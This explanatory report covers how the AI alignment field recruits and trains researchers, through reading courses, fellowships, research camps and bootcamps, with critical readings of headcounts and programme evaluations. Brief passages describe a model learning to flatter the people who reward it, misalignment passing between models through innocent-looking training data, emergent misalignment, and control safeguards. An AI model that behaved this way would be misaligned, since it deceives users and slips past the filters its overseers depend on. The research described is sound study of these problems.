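# How AI alignment recruits and trains its researchers, and what limits the field's growth

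## What alignment research is and why it trains its own people

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, security and governance. Both fields are young and small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025.

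Most newcomers learn the subject outside university courses, in reading groups, workshops and fellowships. A fellowship is a paid research placement, usually three to six months long, under a mentor. The mentor is an established researcher who sets or approves the project and judges the work. Running such programmes is part of what people in the field call field-building, which covers recruiting, training, funding and organising, but not the research itself.

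### What alignment researchers do

Developers train a modern AI model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the behaviour they get can differ from the behaviour they wanted. If people reward a model for answers they like, it may learn to flatter them. Researchers call a system misaligned when it aims at things its developers do not want. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* sets two conditions for any practical remedy. The system has to stay useful enough to compete with less safe ones, and the remedy has to keep working as systems improve. The second condition is harder to meet because researchers worry most about models that nobody has built yet.

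Some researchers therefore experiment on existing models. They look inside a model to work out why it gives its answers (interpretability), design safeguards that would hold even if the model were misaligned (control), or deliberately train a model with a flaw to study that flaw. Others work on theory, trying to define properties a safe system should have and prove theorems about them.

Newcomers' projects are narrower than this may suggest. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs beginners with working researchers, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, some on subjects as far from alignment as the oversight of virus laboratories. One alignment project, from Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, was to build a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule) for how well different AI models work out what a user wants over a conversation of several turns. Models need this skill because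 people seldom say everything they want at once. They hint, correct themselves and change their minds. The project would also give people the same test for comparison.

Another project, from a fellowship that Anthropic runs, began with a model that had a preference for owls. The researchers had it write sequences of numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Anthropic calls this effect subliminal learning, and it appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. The researchers found that misalignment can also pass from one model to another through data that looks innocent. AI developers often train one model to imitate another and filter the training data to keep bad behaviour out, but a filter that checks what the data is about would miss misalignment passed on this way.

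A theoretical project looks different. MATS, a leading fellowship, divides its places into streams, each following the research of one mentor or group of mentors, with its own applicants and projects. Fellows in one London stream use the structure of a system to estimate quantities that people normally estimate by random sampling. For example, people usually estimate how often a neural network gives a certain answer by running it on many random inputs and counting, but this will almost always miss a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. MATS asks applicants to this stream for mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate.

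Newcomers rarely choose their own research question. MATS mentor David Lindner tells applicants not to expect to work on their own idea. Fellows pick from his list of projects and can help reshape them. They then work in teams of two or three with weekly guidance, running the experiments and settling the details mostly on their own. This division makes sense if choosing the problem is harder than carrying out the work. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose problems worth working on and to see early which approaches will fail. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, set direction and need more taste, from contributors, who above all need to program very well. A lead usually also has a research agenda, a set of linked questions and methods pursued over years.

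Research taste is hard to teach in alignment because experts disagree about what good work looks like. 80,000 Hours warns beginners that whatever they work on, someone in the field will probably think it useless, and that some researchers believe certain approaches increase the danger. Even a university that wanted a standard syllabus would find it difficult to write one.

### Why the training grew up outside universities

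According to Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) 25 years earlier. A few established academics took up the subject. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 about an imaginary AI that makes paperclips at everyone's expense, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at UC Berkeley. But until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. So a student who wanted to write a thesis on alignment had few supervisors to ask.

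Funding had the same effect. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so nonprofits turned to private donors, many of them with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a given effort does the most good. Other researchers went to companies such as DeepMind, which in the early 2010s could offer them more resources, research time and prestige than a university. The gap has since widened. According to Transformer, by 2025 training a leading-edge model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

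Much of the work has therefore moved to frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to be in industry to study the best models. They may be partly wrong, since some company employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics do.

Academia is also slow. A doctorate can take six years, and even the fastest conferences need about three months to publish a paper. People who expect AI to overtake human abilities within a few years won't want to spend all that time as students, so a twelve-week fellowship suits them much better. Speed probably explains why the separate route has lasted, since the old suspicion no longer can. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Members of UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate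 reading group, finished with a team project of their own, much as they might in a training programme outside the university.

Universities have remained involved, though. According to 80,000 Hours' guide to technical work, parts of which date from around 2023, the large majority of research leads have a PhD. Some professors at MIT and Berkeley now find junior collaborators by offering projects through SPAR, one of the field's own programs. AI companies have started training people as well. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it.

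### How many people work in the field

The independent analyst Stephen McAleese produced the most cited count. It uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time people count as one. In 2022 he estimated 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives about 600 and 500 for 2025. The last column shows the yearly growth rates implied by these estimates, compounded over three years.

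| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

These rates are rough. McAleese listed every organisation he could find and guessed the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The 2025 list is longer than the 2022 one, partly because it adds groups that already existed in 2022. This affects the non-technical rate most. About 290 of the 489 people in his non-technical table work at organisations that existed in 2022, nearly three times his estimate for the whole non-technical field that year. Some of those organisations will have hired since, but much of the 71% must come from counting more organisations.

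The technical figure is more reliable. The organisations in the 2025 list that existed in 2022 add up to 386 people, compared with 604 active in 2025, which is growth of 16% a year. That is probably too low, because the calculation uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it opened. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. McAleese's curve, fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025, gives 21% a year and relies on the same assumption. Technical AI safety has therefore probably been growing by about a fifth to a quarter each year. One reader of his analysis put the growth in staff who make AI more capable at 30 to 40%, and 80,000 Hours also judges that the industry is growing faster than the safety field.

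McAleese's estimate of the field's size is less reliable than his estimate of its growth. He counted people at organisations he recognised as doing AI safety, which leaves out researchers who do similar work in ordinary computer science departments. He also put only 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which surprised several readers. Another reader noticed that each new version of the count had raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this pattern that the true current figure was 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical people in 2025. The count also includes AI safety organisations that work on security or forecasting, so it gives no separate number for alignment.

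For 2026 there are only partial figures. In March the columnist Parmy Olson published a count of safety staff at four companies, reprinted in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The research firm Glass.ai had searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It put 119 of them at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's number. But Glass.ai's count was broad and included fellows on temporary contracts and people who work on chatbots' effects on mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to provide better ones.

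According to another 2026 figure, from 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, have full-time AI safety jobs. If the field still had the 1,100 members McAleese counted, this one course provider would have taught about nine in ten of them. More likely, the field is much larger than his count or BlueDot defines AI safety jobs more loosely, and quite possibly both are true. Even a field of 2,200, twice his count, would be only slightly larger than the group of roughly 2,000 research fellows whom field-builders expect to train in 2026 alone.

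It is unclear how much of the growth the training programmes caused. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people, and over 60% named a particular field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path. That is decent evidence that the projects reach the people who later join, but weaker evidence of how much difference they made, because the survey covered people already in the field, some of whom might have found another way in. Interest in AI of every kind was also rising over the same years.

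### From newcomer to mentor

The usual route starts with a podcast, an essay or a university group, followed by a reading group or an introductory course. A workshop or bootcamp then gives intensive practice in technical skills. Some people also try part-time research. SPAR projects take 5 to 20 hours a week, and many successful participants had never done research before. Next comes a fellowship, whose participants are called fellows, or "scholars" in older documents. At MATS, a fellow gets twelve weeks with a mentor and a research manager, an employee of the programme who helps fellows plan and finish their projects but does not set the research direction. Most fellows who apply for a 6 to 12 month extension get one. Fellows then look for jobs at frontier AI companies, nonprofits, universities or government institutes. The last step is to mentor others, which can happen early, partly because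 senior mentors are scarce. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow. Joseph Bloom, who studied under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda at MATS, went on to mentor a project at LASR, another training programme.

Some people skip steps. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally able people move from other quantitative fields in under a year, and it tells strong software engineers that they can apply for some research jobs straight away.

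## Reading groups, courses and university groups

In a facilitated reading group, a handful of people read the same texts each week and meet for an hour or two to discuss them. A facilitator prepares questions, keeps the conversation on topic and helps when nobody has understood the reading. After the last session, members may spend a few weeks on a small project of their own.

The best-known syllabus for such groups came out of a reading group at the University of Cambridge that was going badly. Jamie Bernardi, who ran it, recalls in *How educational courses help build fields* (2024) that newcomers couldn't follow the technical papers and didn't come back, while the regulars kept having to explain the same ideas. In 2020 the usual advice to beginners was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a call. Beginners who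 read the forum couldn't tell the important posts from the half-finished ones. Calls used up researchers' time, and having to ask for one put off anyone afraid of looking foolish.

Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, and Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, put together a curriculum to prepare people for the reading group. When the pandemic began, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied. The course became AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, named for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. BlueDot Impact took it over in 2022.

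### Taking the course

By early 2023 the course consisted of eight weeks of reading and online discussion and four weeks on a project. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* says the workload was about four hours a week so that people could keep their jobs or continue their studies.

Each week, participants in the June 2024 round, which BlueDot Impact later reviewed in detail, did the readings, answered comprehension questions, marked the answers and joined a video call. During the calls, they split into small rooms to teach each other parts of the material, then regrouped. The second session covered what AI alignment is, and the fifth covered control and ways to make a model's safeguards more robust and remove dangerous knowledge from it. Participants rated the readings for the sixth session, on interpretability, the highest, but also complained about them the most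 because they found them so hard.

Attendance fell to 67% by the eighth session. BlueDot broke up some groups that had become too small, which annoyed participants who then had to change their meeting time.

Participants have about 20 hours for the project. They fill in a proposal template, set a goal each week, swap feedback with each other and submit a write-up for a judge to score. Half of the participants submitted something, and BlueDot rated 56% of the submissions as high quality, so 28% of participants finished with a high-quality project. In the February 2023 round, only 17% submitted anything. BlueDot isn't sure what caused the improvement but suspects the templates, the weekly goals and the decision to keep people in the same group throughout.

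The courses have since become shorter. BlueDot Impact now runs four, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, which is free and takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. Each unit has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour call with about eight other people. The course covers how quickly AI might advance, what could go wrong, what incentives companies and governments face, and which strategies people have proposed.

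BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours and is meant for students who know roughly how developers train a language model. It covers training on human feedback, interpretability, tests for dangerous behaviour, control, and scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. A project is no longer a standard part of the course, but graduates can apply for a separate "Project Sprint", in which they work with an expert. Those who don't do the sprint will have read and discussed research without attempting any.

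According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total had passed 10,000 by 2026. These figures include governance and biosecurity students and don't show how many people finished. If attendance was like that of June 2024, about a third stopped coming before the end.

### University groups

Student groups often run the same kind of course in person. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes one in Christchurch, New Zealand, where students built an eight-week course from BlueDot's materials. Student groups sometimes call these reading courses fellowships, though they are not research placements. About nine people came each week, most of them computer science students. The university's computer science society helped advertise the course, and the local effective altruism group gave some money.

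Organisers have to decide how much to say about catastrophe when they advertise. Many of the Christchurch students had joined because they were interested in AI and didn't know why its safety might matter, so the organiser recommends spending the first week on that. *AI safety university organizing*, a guide collecting the opinions of organisers at 13 groups, describes one group that presented its course as a look at AI's effects on society and let the readings introduce the worst risks gradually. A physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research found the subject much bigger than she had expected. This gentler approach probably attracts a wider range of people, though some of them may feel that the group wasn't open with them at the start.

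Only 37 of the top 100 US universities have an AI safety group, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026). Duke, New York University and Johns Hopkins are among those without one. Chin and Rodskog blame the way groups start. A student has to learn about AI safety at a university where nobody teaches it, find out that support exists, and be willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone and often on top of other ambitious plans. Through their new project, they look for students who might do this, talk to them for 20 minutes and help the promising ones find co-founders.

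Much of the support comes from Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 that also runs SPAR. In July 2025 it took over the funding of AI safety organisers from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). Through Pathfinder, Kairos funds student organisers and pairs each with a more experienced one. Kairos (2026) reports that the programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. For most of that time Kairos had a very small team, and in January 2026 its three employees were also running SPAR.

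Kairos has since grown to 12 people and wants 18 by the end of the year, after Coefficient Giving granted it $50 million for two years. It is hiring a team just for university groups and plans to pay regional organisers who would each look after several of them, which suggests it no longer thinks that money and a mentor are enough.

A group also loses its organisers when they graduate, and few make a career of organising. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), most organisers still want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better.

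### Why courses can grow quickly

In 2022 BlueDot Impact had too few facilitators for its discussion groups and was sending contacts last-minute messages asking them to facilitate. It describes the shortage as a significant barrier to growth. BlueDot then began hiring facilitators to work half-time to full-time, each leading five to ten groups. With eight people per group, that is 40 to 80 participants per facilitator.

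No research mentor could supervise that many people, because each research project raises questions nobody has answered and the mentor has to judge whether the answers are any good, while a facilitator takes every group through the same readings and gets better with repetition. BlueDot advertises its facilitators as AI safety experts, but it selects them by having them lead a mock discussion, which tests whether they can teach.

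Administration also takes less staff time than it did. In 2022 two employees spent two weeks assessing applications, and one then spent three months on logistics. Software now does most of this work, and running a course takes about a fifth of one person's time.

Other people can also run BlueDot's courses independently. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes (2026) tells local groups that they can start using the curricula straight away, largely without asking permission. The people who advise organisers don't need to know much about research. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* asks its mentors for about a year's experience of running a university group. Mentors talk to a new organiser once a week for three weeks, then every month or two.

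### What courses don't teach

Participants in the June 2024 round learned the material well, and most of those BlueDot Impact interviewed could give the gist of the main techniques. Their skills improved less. BlueDot judged that most people's research taste had gone from "poor" to "okay" and that few had developed good taste, which is not surprising after a 20-hour project. Some participants got stuck on programming problems and wanted more technical help, and others in their group often worked on different subjects and couldn't give useful feedback.

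BlueDot considered admitting only people who already thought critically, wrote well and could tell good research ideas from bad ones, so that the course could focus on motivation and knowledge. It found that few applicants would qualify. Bootcamps teach programming, but people can't develop research taste until they do research under supervision. Żurek thinks reading groups don't prepare people to run field-building programmes either, because that work depends on knowing the field's people, organisations and priorities first-hand.

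### How many go on to work in the field

The most quoted result for this stage, from BlueDot Impact's own analysis, is that 37% of its 2022 students went on to work full time on AI safety. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, and it used all 342 people as the denominator, including any who dropped out. About two years later, its staff looked each of them up on LinkedIn and elsewhere online, and in January 2024 they also sent out a survey. They found 123 people working roughly full time on AI safety, which is 36% rather than 37%.

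| BlueDot's 2022 course | People | Share of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when accepted | 18 | 5% |
| Joined later, having planned to | 85 | 25% |
| Joined later, having shown no interest in such a career | 20 | 6% |
| Total working on AI safety about two years later | 123 | 36% |

BlueDot claims only to have helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. The 20 are stronger evidence, because BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of the 20. If BlueDot is right about them, that would be very cheap for a new full-time worker.

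But ChatGPT came out between the application and the follow-up, and a lot of people became interested in AI without taking any course. Some of the 20 might have become interested anyway. On the other hand, some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course, so the true effect could be higher or lower than 6%.

Bernardi thinks nobody will ever know, because people take the course when they are already interested in the subject. This seems too pessimistic. BlueDot made no offer to 108 of its 2022 applicants and could look them up in the same way. They were probably weaker candidates on average, which would make the course look more effective than it was, but the result would still show how often interested people enter the field without the course. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, recommends this kind of comparison and found that none of the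 17 programmes she checked, including BlueDot and Pathfinder, had published one.

BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters objects that it doesn't define an impactful role or give a denominator or a method. The claim is also hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' report that nearly 1,000 former students have full-time AI safety jobs, since a quarter of 10,000 students would be 2,500. Jobs in biosecurity and people who never graduated may explain some of the difference. A rate of 1,000 out of 10,000 is also much lower than the rate in 2022. Recent students have had less time to find jobs, and the early ones were probably more committed, since they sought out the subject before it was popular.

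There is no comparable rate for university groups. Kairos traced about 80 people from all its programmes to full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations, but it doesn't say what share of participants this is. Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on careers. The survey covered only people already in the field, so it can't show what share of group members go on to work in it.

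### Disputes over the syllabus

Some researchers doubted from the start that the field needed a course. They had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and thought anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi admits that people willing to do this were likely to become good researchers, but he replies that even very able people waste time making their own syllabus and may never come across the most important ideas, and that the field needed more people anyway. Others worried that a course about AGI would inspire some students to build it. BlueDot answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT one more course could add little to the attention AGI was getting. Bernardi concedes that this didn't satisfy everyone.

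The more lasting complaint is that the course leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Critics on the field's online forums say it steers people towards experiments on current models, the kind of work that AI companies hire for. BlueDot dropped its week on agent foundations, theoretical research into how powerful goal-directed systems would behave. A facilitator on the June 2024 round suggested that the techniques in the course don't help people see how to address alignment's fundamental problems.

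In a guide to what that round had left out, BlueDot Impact replied that eight part-time weeks can't cover everything. The guide briefly introduces agent foundations and several other neglected subjects. BlueDot also concedes to its critics that future AI may not resemble today's models and that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. Still, one commenter on Bernardi's essay who wanted to create a separate theory course called the cut reasonable, since most beginners would get little from a single week on the subject and many would wonder why they were studying it. That seems right for a first course, but a student who takes only this one may think that alignment consists of the techniques on the syllabus.

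Some facilitators worried that the course didn't make its focus on catastrophic risk clear enough. BlueDot agreed, blamed the second session, and said participants often failed to grasp how bad such risks could be. Some people found the discussion in the governance session too centred on the United States.

Any syllabus presents somebody's view of the field. Bernardi doesn't deny this, but he thinks full agreement on a curriculum is impossible and that writing one down at least gives critics something specific to argue with. This works well for researchers, who know the alternatives, but beginners mostly don't know them. BlueDot now aims its strategy course at people who already doubt that AI companies have a serious plan. People who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to apply, so the discussion groups will tend to lack those best placed to challenge the readings.

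## Workshops, research camps and bootcamps

After an introductory course, people can try alignment research at three kinds of short event. At research workshops, people spend several days together on open problems. At research camps, beginners form teams and try a project. Bootcamps teach the programming that most experiments require.

### MIRI's workshops

MIRI started holding week-long workshops for mathematicians in 2012. One in April 2013 led to a theorem about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Levine (2026) still uses the theorem in *Math for AI Safety* to interest mathematicians in the field.

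The players in the theorem are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it, and so both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so the proof that both FairBots cooperate exists.

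A few mathematicians can make progress on a problem like this in a week, without computers or much knowledge of AI. Beginners need more help. In 2015 MIRI added a three-week summer fellows programme for potential researchers. In February 2018 it began AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop series run jointly with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. *AIRCS Workshop* is a critical account by one participant, Arthur. A staff member who replied to it said AIRCS held about nine workshops a year, with some 15 participants each.

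Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic, applied to MIRI for an internship. He passed a quiz and two interviews, did a well-paid two-day programming task, and got a free trip to California for a four-day workshop. Participants spent much of the workshop practising CFAR's techniques on their personal problems and "circling", a group exercise in putting one's feelings into words. Arthur's biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the staff helping him with this problem might have a say in whether he got one. He left without knowing what a programmer could do about alignment or why the staff thought the danger was so great, and MIRI rejected him half a week later.

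Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, confirmed that the workshop had made the difference. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to start immediately, but thought he was clever enough to be worth the risk. Shlegeris believed he had warned Arthur that the situation would be awkward, and wished he knew how to handle it better. Anna Salamon of CFAR replied that recruiting for MIRI was only one purpose, and that she hoped participants would go into many kinds of AI safety work. She wrote that the organisers kept adjusting the format, but that progress was slow.

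Another commenter defended the method, arguing that both sides learn more from several days together than from a two-hour interview, and thought most participants minded the mixture less than Arthur did. That may well be true, and Arthur was glad he went. But Shlegeris kept asking participants where they disagreed with him, and an applicant has good reason to hide disagreement from a possible employer. Arthur withheld his real objection to a talk on how soon advanced AI might arrive, partly because he thought raising it wouldn't help his chances.

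### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp began because Linda Linsefors wanted people to do alignment research with. At an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017, she looked for others who might rent a venue and try it with her. She and four other volunteers planned a small pilot in a 12-person flat on Gran Canaria. About 30 people applied, most of them good candidates, so the organisers booked a hostel instead.

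The first camp took place in April 2018, with 20 people in five teams and no teachers. Participants proposed topics, formed teams around the most popular ones and read up on them online for about six weeks beforehand, which left most of the ten-day camp for research. Because experts were scarce, the organisers wanted to ask them only for occasional advice, but many senior researchers were slow to answer emails. Emailing them before the teams had chosen topics would have meant contacting many of the wrong people, but waiting until the topics were clear could leave too little time to get a reply.

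The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded one team to continue its work, and at least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety. Most organisers were too exhausted to lead another camp soon, so some participants took over. AI Safety Camp has kept a record of its later development.

| Camp | Place | Applicants | Joined | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (April 2018) | Gran Canaria | 31 | 20 | €579 |
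| 2 (October 2018) | near Prague | 57 | 27 | €547 |
| 3 (spring 2019) | Madrid | 69 | 28 | €750 |
| 4 (May 2020) | online | 36 | 24 | $465 |
| 5 (2021) | online | 39 | 22 | $463 |
| 6 (early 2022) | online | 229 | 45 | $67 |
| 7 (October 2022) | near Prague | by invitation | 11 | about $2,000 |
| 8 (2023) | online | 219 | 65 | $383 |
| 9 (2024) | online | 240 | 122 | $770 |
| 10 (2025) | online | 418 | 156 | no figure |

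From the eighth camp on, the table includes team members but not project leaders. The recent costs are mostly stipends and seem to exclude the organisers' pay. AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* for the eleventh camp put that pay at $61,000 for two people running 25 projects. With five people on each project, about the average in 2025, including it would add nearly $500 per person.

AI Safety Camp moved online in 2020 and has stayed online except for one small meeting in Prague. Participants used to come up with the topics, but since 2023 people with a project in mind have applied to lead it, and everyone else has applied to join a team. Project leads did much of the work that had worn out the volunteers in 2018, so two organisers could run the 2024 camp, the largest until then. The camp ran on the same model for three months in early 2026.

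Participants have got to know fewer people as the camp has grown. They rated their likelihood of asking someone from another team for help at 3.3 out of 5 in 2020 and 2.5 in 2024. Their satisfaction with their own productivity stayed around 3.5. The later ratings are less reliable because only 44 people returned the form in 2024.

The most thorough evaluation comes from Arb Research, a consultancy hired by the organisers. It looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and found that 21 had published something on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project. Eight of those 21, or 7.9% of the full sample, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

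Arb also surveyed 249 former participants, of whom 24 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had given them a nudge. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the four are 1.6% of everyone Arb asked. Arb settled on a rate of 5 to 10%, with 70% probability.

From this, Arb Research calculated that each new researcher costs $12,000 to $30,000, a range AI Safety Camp has used when raising money. But these are Arb's two middle estimates. For a camp of 100 people, its full range runs from $6,000, if the camp costs $60,000 and 10 participants become researchers, to $60,000, if it costs $300,000 and 5 do.

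The estimate also depends on guessing what eight people would have done without the camp. Arb's directors are former participants, which the evaluation discloses, and one of them, Gavin Leech, appears in it as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Sam Holton, who carried out the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed and was surprised to find several clear cases. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, went on to work at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. But Arb couldn't judge how good the new researchers' work was, which a funder would want to know before comparing the camp with a grant to someone already in the field.

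One commenter objected that the camps differed too much to evaluate together. Arb agreed that the early ones probably attracted more committed people, which was why it based its main estimate on three online camps. The camp has since grown to several times the size of those three, so the rate may no longer hold.

AI Safety Camp's funding remains uncertain, and in early 2026 Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked donors for at least $20,000. The organisers plan to examine the assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously during the application process, and they want more projects on slowing down AI development.

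### From Redwood's bootcamp to ARENA

Redwood Research ran a three-week machine learning bootcamp, MLAB, in January 2022 and again that summer. Its curriculum became the basis for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), founded by Callum McDougall, according to *ARENA*, a web page by someone who studied the material in a group.

The second run of ARENA, in May and June 2023, lasted six weeks and included a chapter on training at scale that the programme has since dropped. The organisers also wanted participants to form their own views about competing research agendas, which is no longer a main goal. The main goals are now to find strong participants, teach them, introduce them to the field and speed up their careers.

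ARENA now takes five weeks, the first of them optional, in a shared AI safety office in London. It pays for travel, housing and meals but gives no stipend. ARENA 8.0, held in May and June 2026, received 571 applications. Of the 27 people who attended, 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working on one, and eight came from AI safety work or fellowships. Participants have to program well in Python before they arrive.

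A typical day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises together in pairs, calling a teaching assistant over when they are stuck. At the end of the day they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses what they write about their partner to improve future pairings. Many participants thought pair programming was the most valuable part of the course, though they disagreed about it more than about anything else.

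In the optional week, participants learn how to build and train a neural network. Nearly all of them took it.

The next week covers interpretability. Participants build a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and then look inside trained ones. In one exercise, they study how a model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". To find which components pick out the right name, they replace some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run with different names and see whether the answer changes. This was the most popular week, but some pairs got through only about half the material.

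Participants spend the third week on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They build one agent that learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and another that adjusts its behaviour directly in small steps. They then use the second method to train a language model on human feedback. On average, they thought this material would have taken them 3.3 weeks to learn on their own, longer than any other part of the course.

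The fourth week covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Participants use a language model to help write a multiple-choice test, then run the test on current models. They also build an agent that can use tools, and study AI control. Several found these exercises less polished than the earlier ones and wanted to know what separates a good evaluation from a bad one. They estimated that they could have learned the material on their own in 1.3 weeks.

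In the last week, everyone does a small research project, usually replicating a published paper and extending its results if there is time. They also hear career talks and can speak with alumni who now work in the field.

ARENA prepared its largest curriculum expansion between the January and May runs of 2026. The new chapter on alignment science includes exercises on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Participants liked the new material, but some of the exercise sets take longer than a day.

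### What ARENA's surveys show

ARENA surveyed all 29 people who finished the seventh run and all 26 who finished the eighth, before and after the course. The table gives their average ratings of their own competence, out of ten.

| Subject | 7.0 before | 7.0 after | 8.0 before | 8.0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 6.2 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
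| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |

Participants in the eighth run were more confident about particular tasks than about whole subjects. They rated themselves 9.2 for building a simple transformer from scratch and 8.3 for building a language-model agent. That is about what one would hope for after a week on each subject, since they can build the standard tools and have some idea of how much they still don't know.

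These are opinions, though, and ARENA did not repeat its entrance test at the end. The eighth group had more academic experience than any before it but rated itself lower at the start, which ARENA attributes to doctoral students from other fields being especially aware of what they lacked. If so, the ratings depend partly on how modest people are. Enjoyment also fell, from 9.7 to 8.8. About ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for going too fast, and about as many praised them.

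Participants in ARENA's eighth run estimated that learning the four weeks of taught material on their own would have taken them 9.6 weeks, so the bootcamp saved them a useful but not dramatic five or six weeks. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all. This is probably the better argument for a bootcamp, because ARENA's exercises are online and anyone disciplined enough could do them at home.

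It is also an expensive way to provide motivation. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA. If this paid for the three runs between spring 2025 and February 2026, with about 28 people in each, the cost was nearly £10,000 a participant. The figure could be lower, since some of the money may have gone into writing new material that other people also use.

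The effect on careers is less clear. On the last day of the eighth run, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them because they were at ARENA. After the seventh run, four of the 29 participants were in a hiring process, one of them because of the course. The last day is too early to count most of the jobs that might follow. In its call for applicants, ARENA mentions former participants at the testing organisations Apollo Research and METR, at the UK AI Security Institute, and in fellowships such as MATS, but doesn't say how many.

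Most participants rated the shared office very highly, and many said they learned about the field over lunch with the people who work there. Some of those people may later hire them, so Arthur's difficulty partly remains. But an ARENA participant has already been admitted and isn't waiting for the teaching staff to decide whether to hire them.

### Meetings for established researchers

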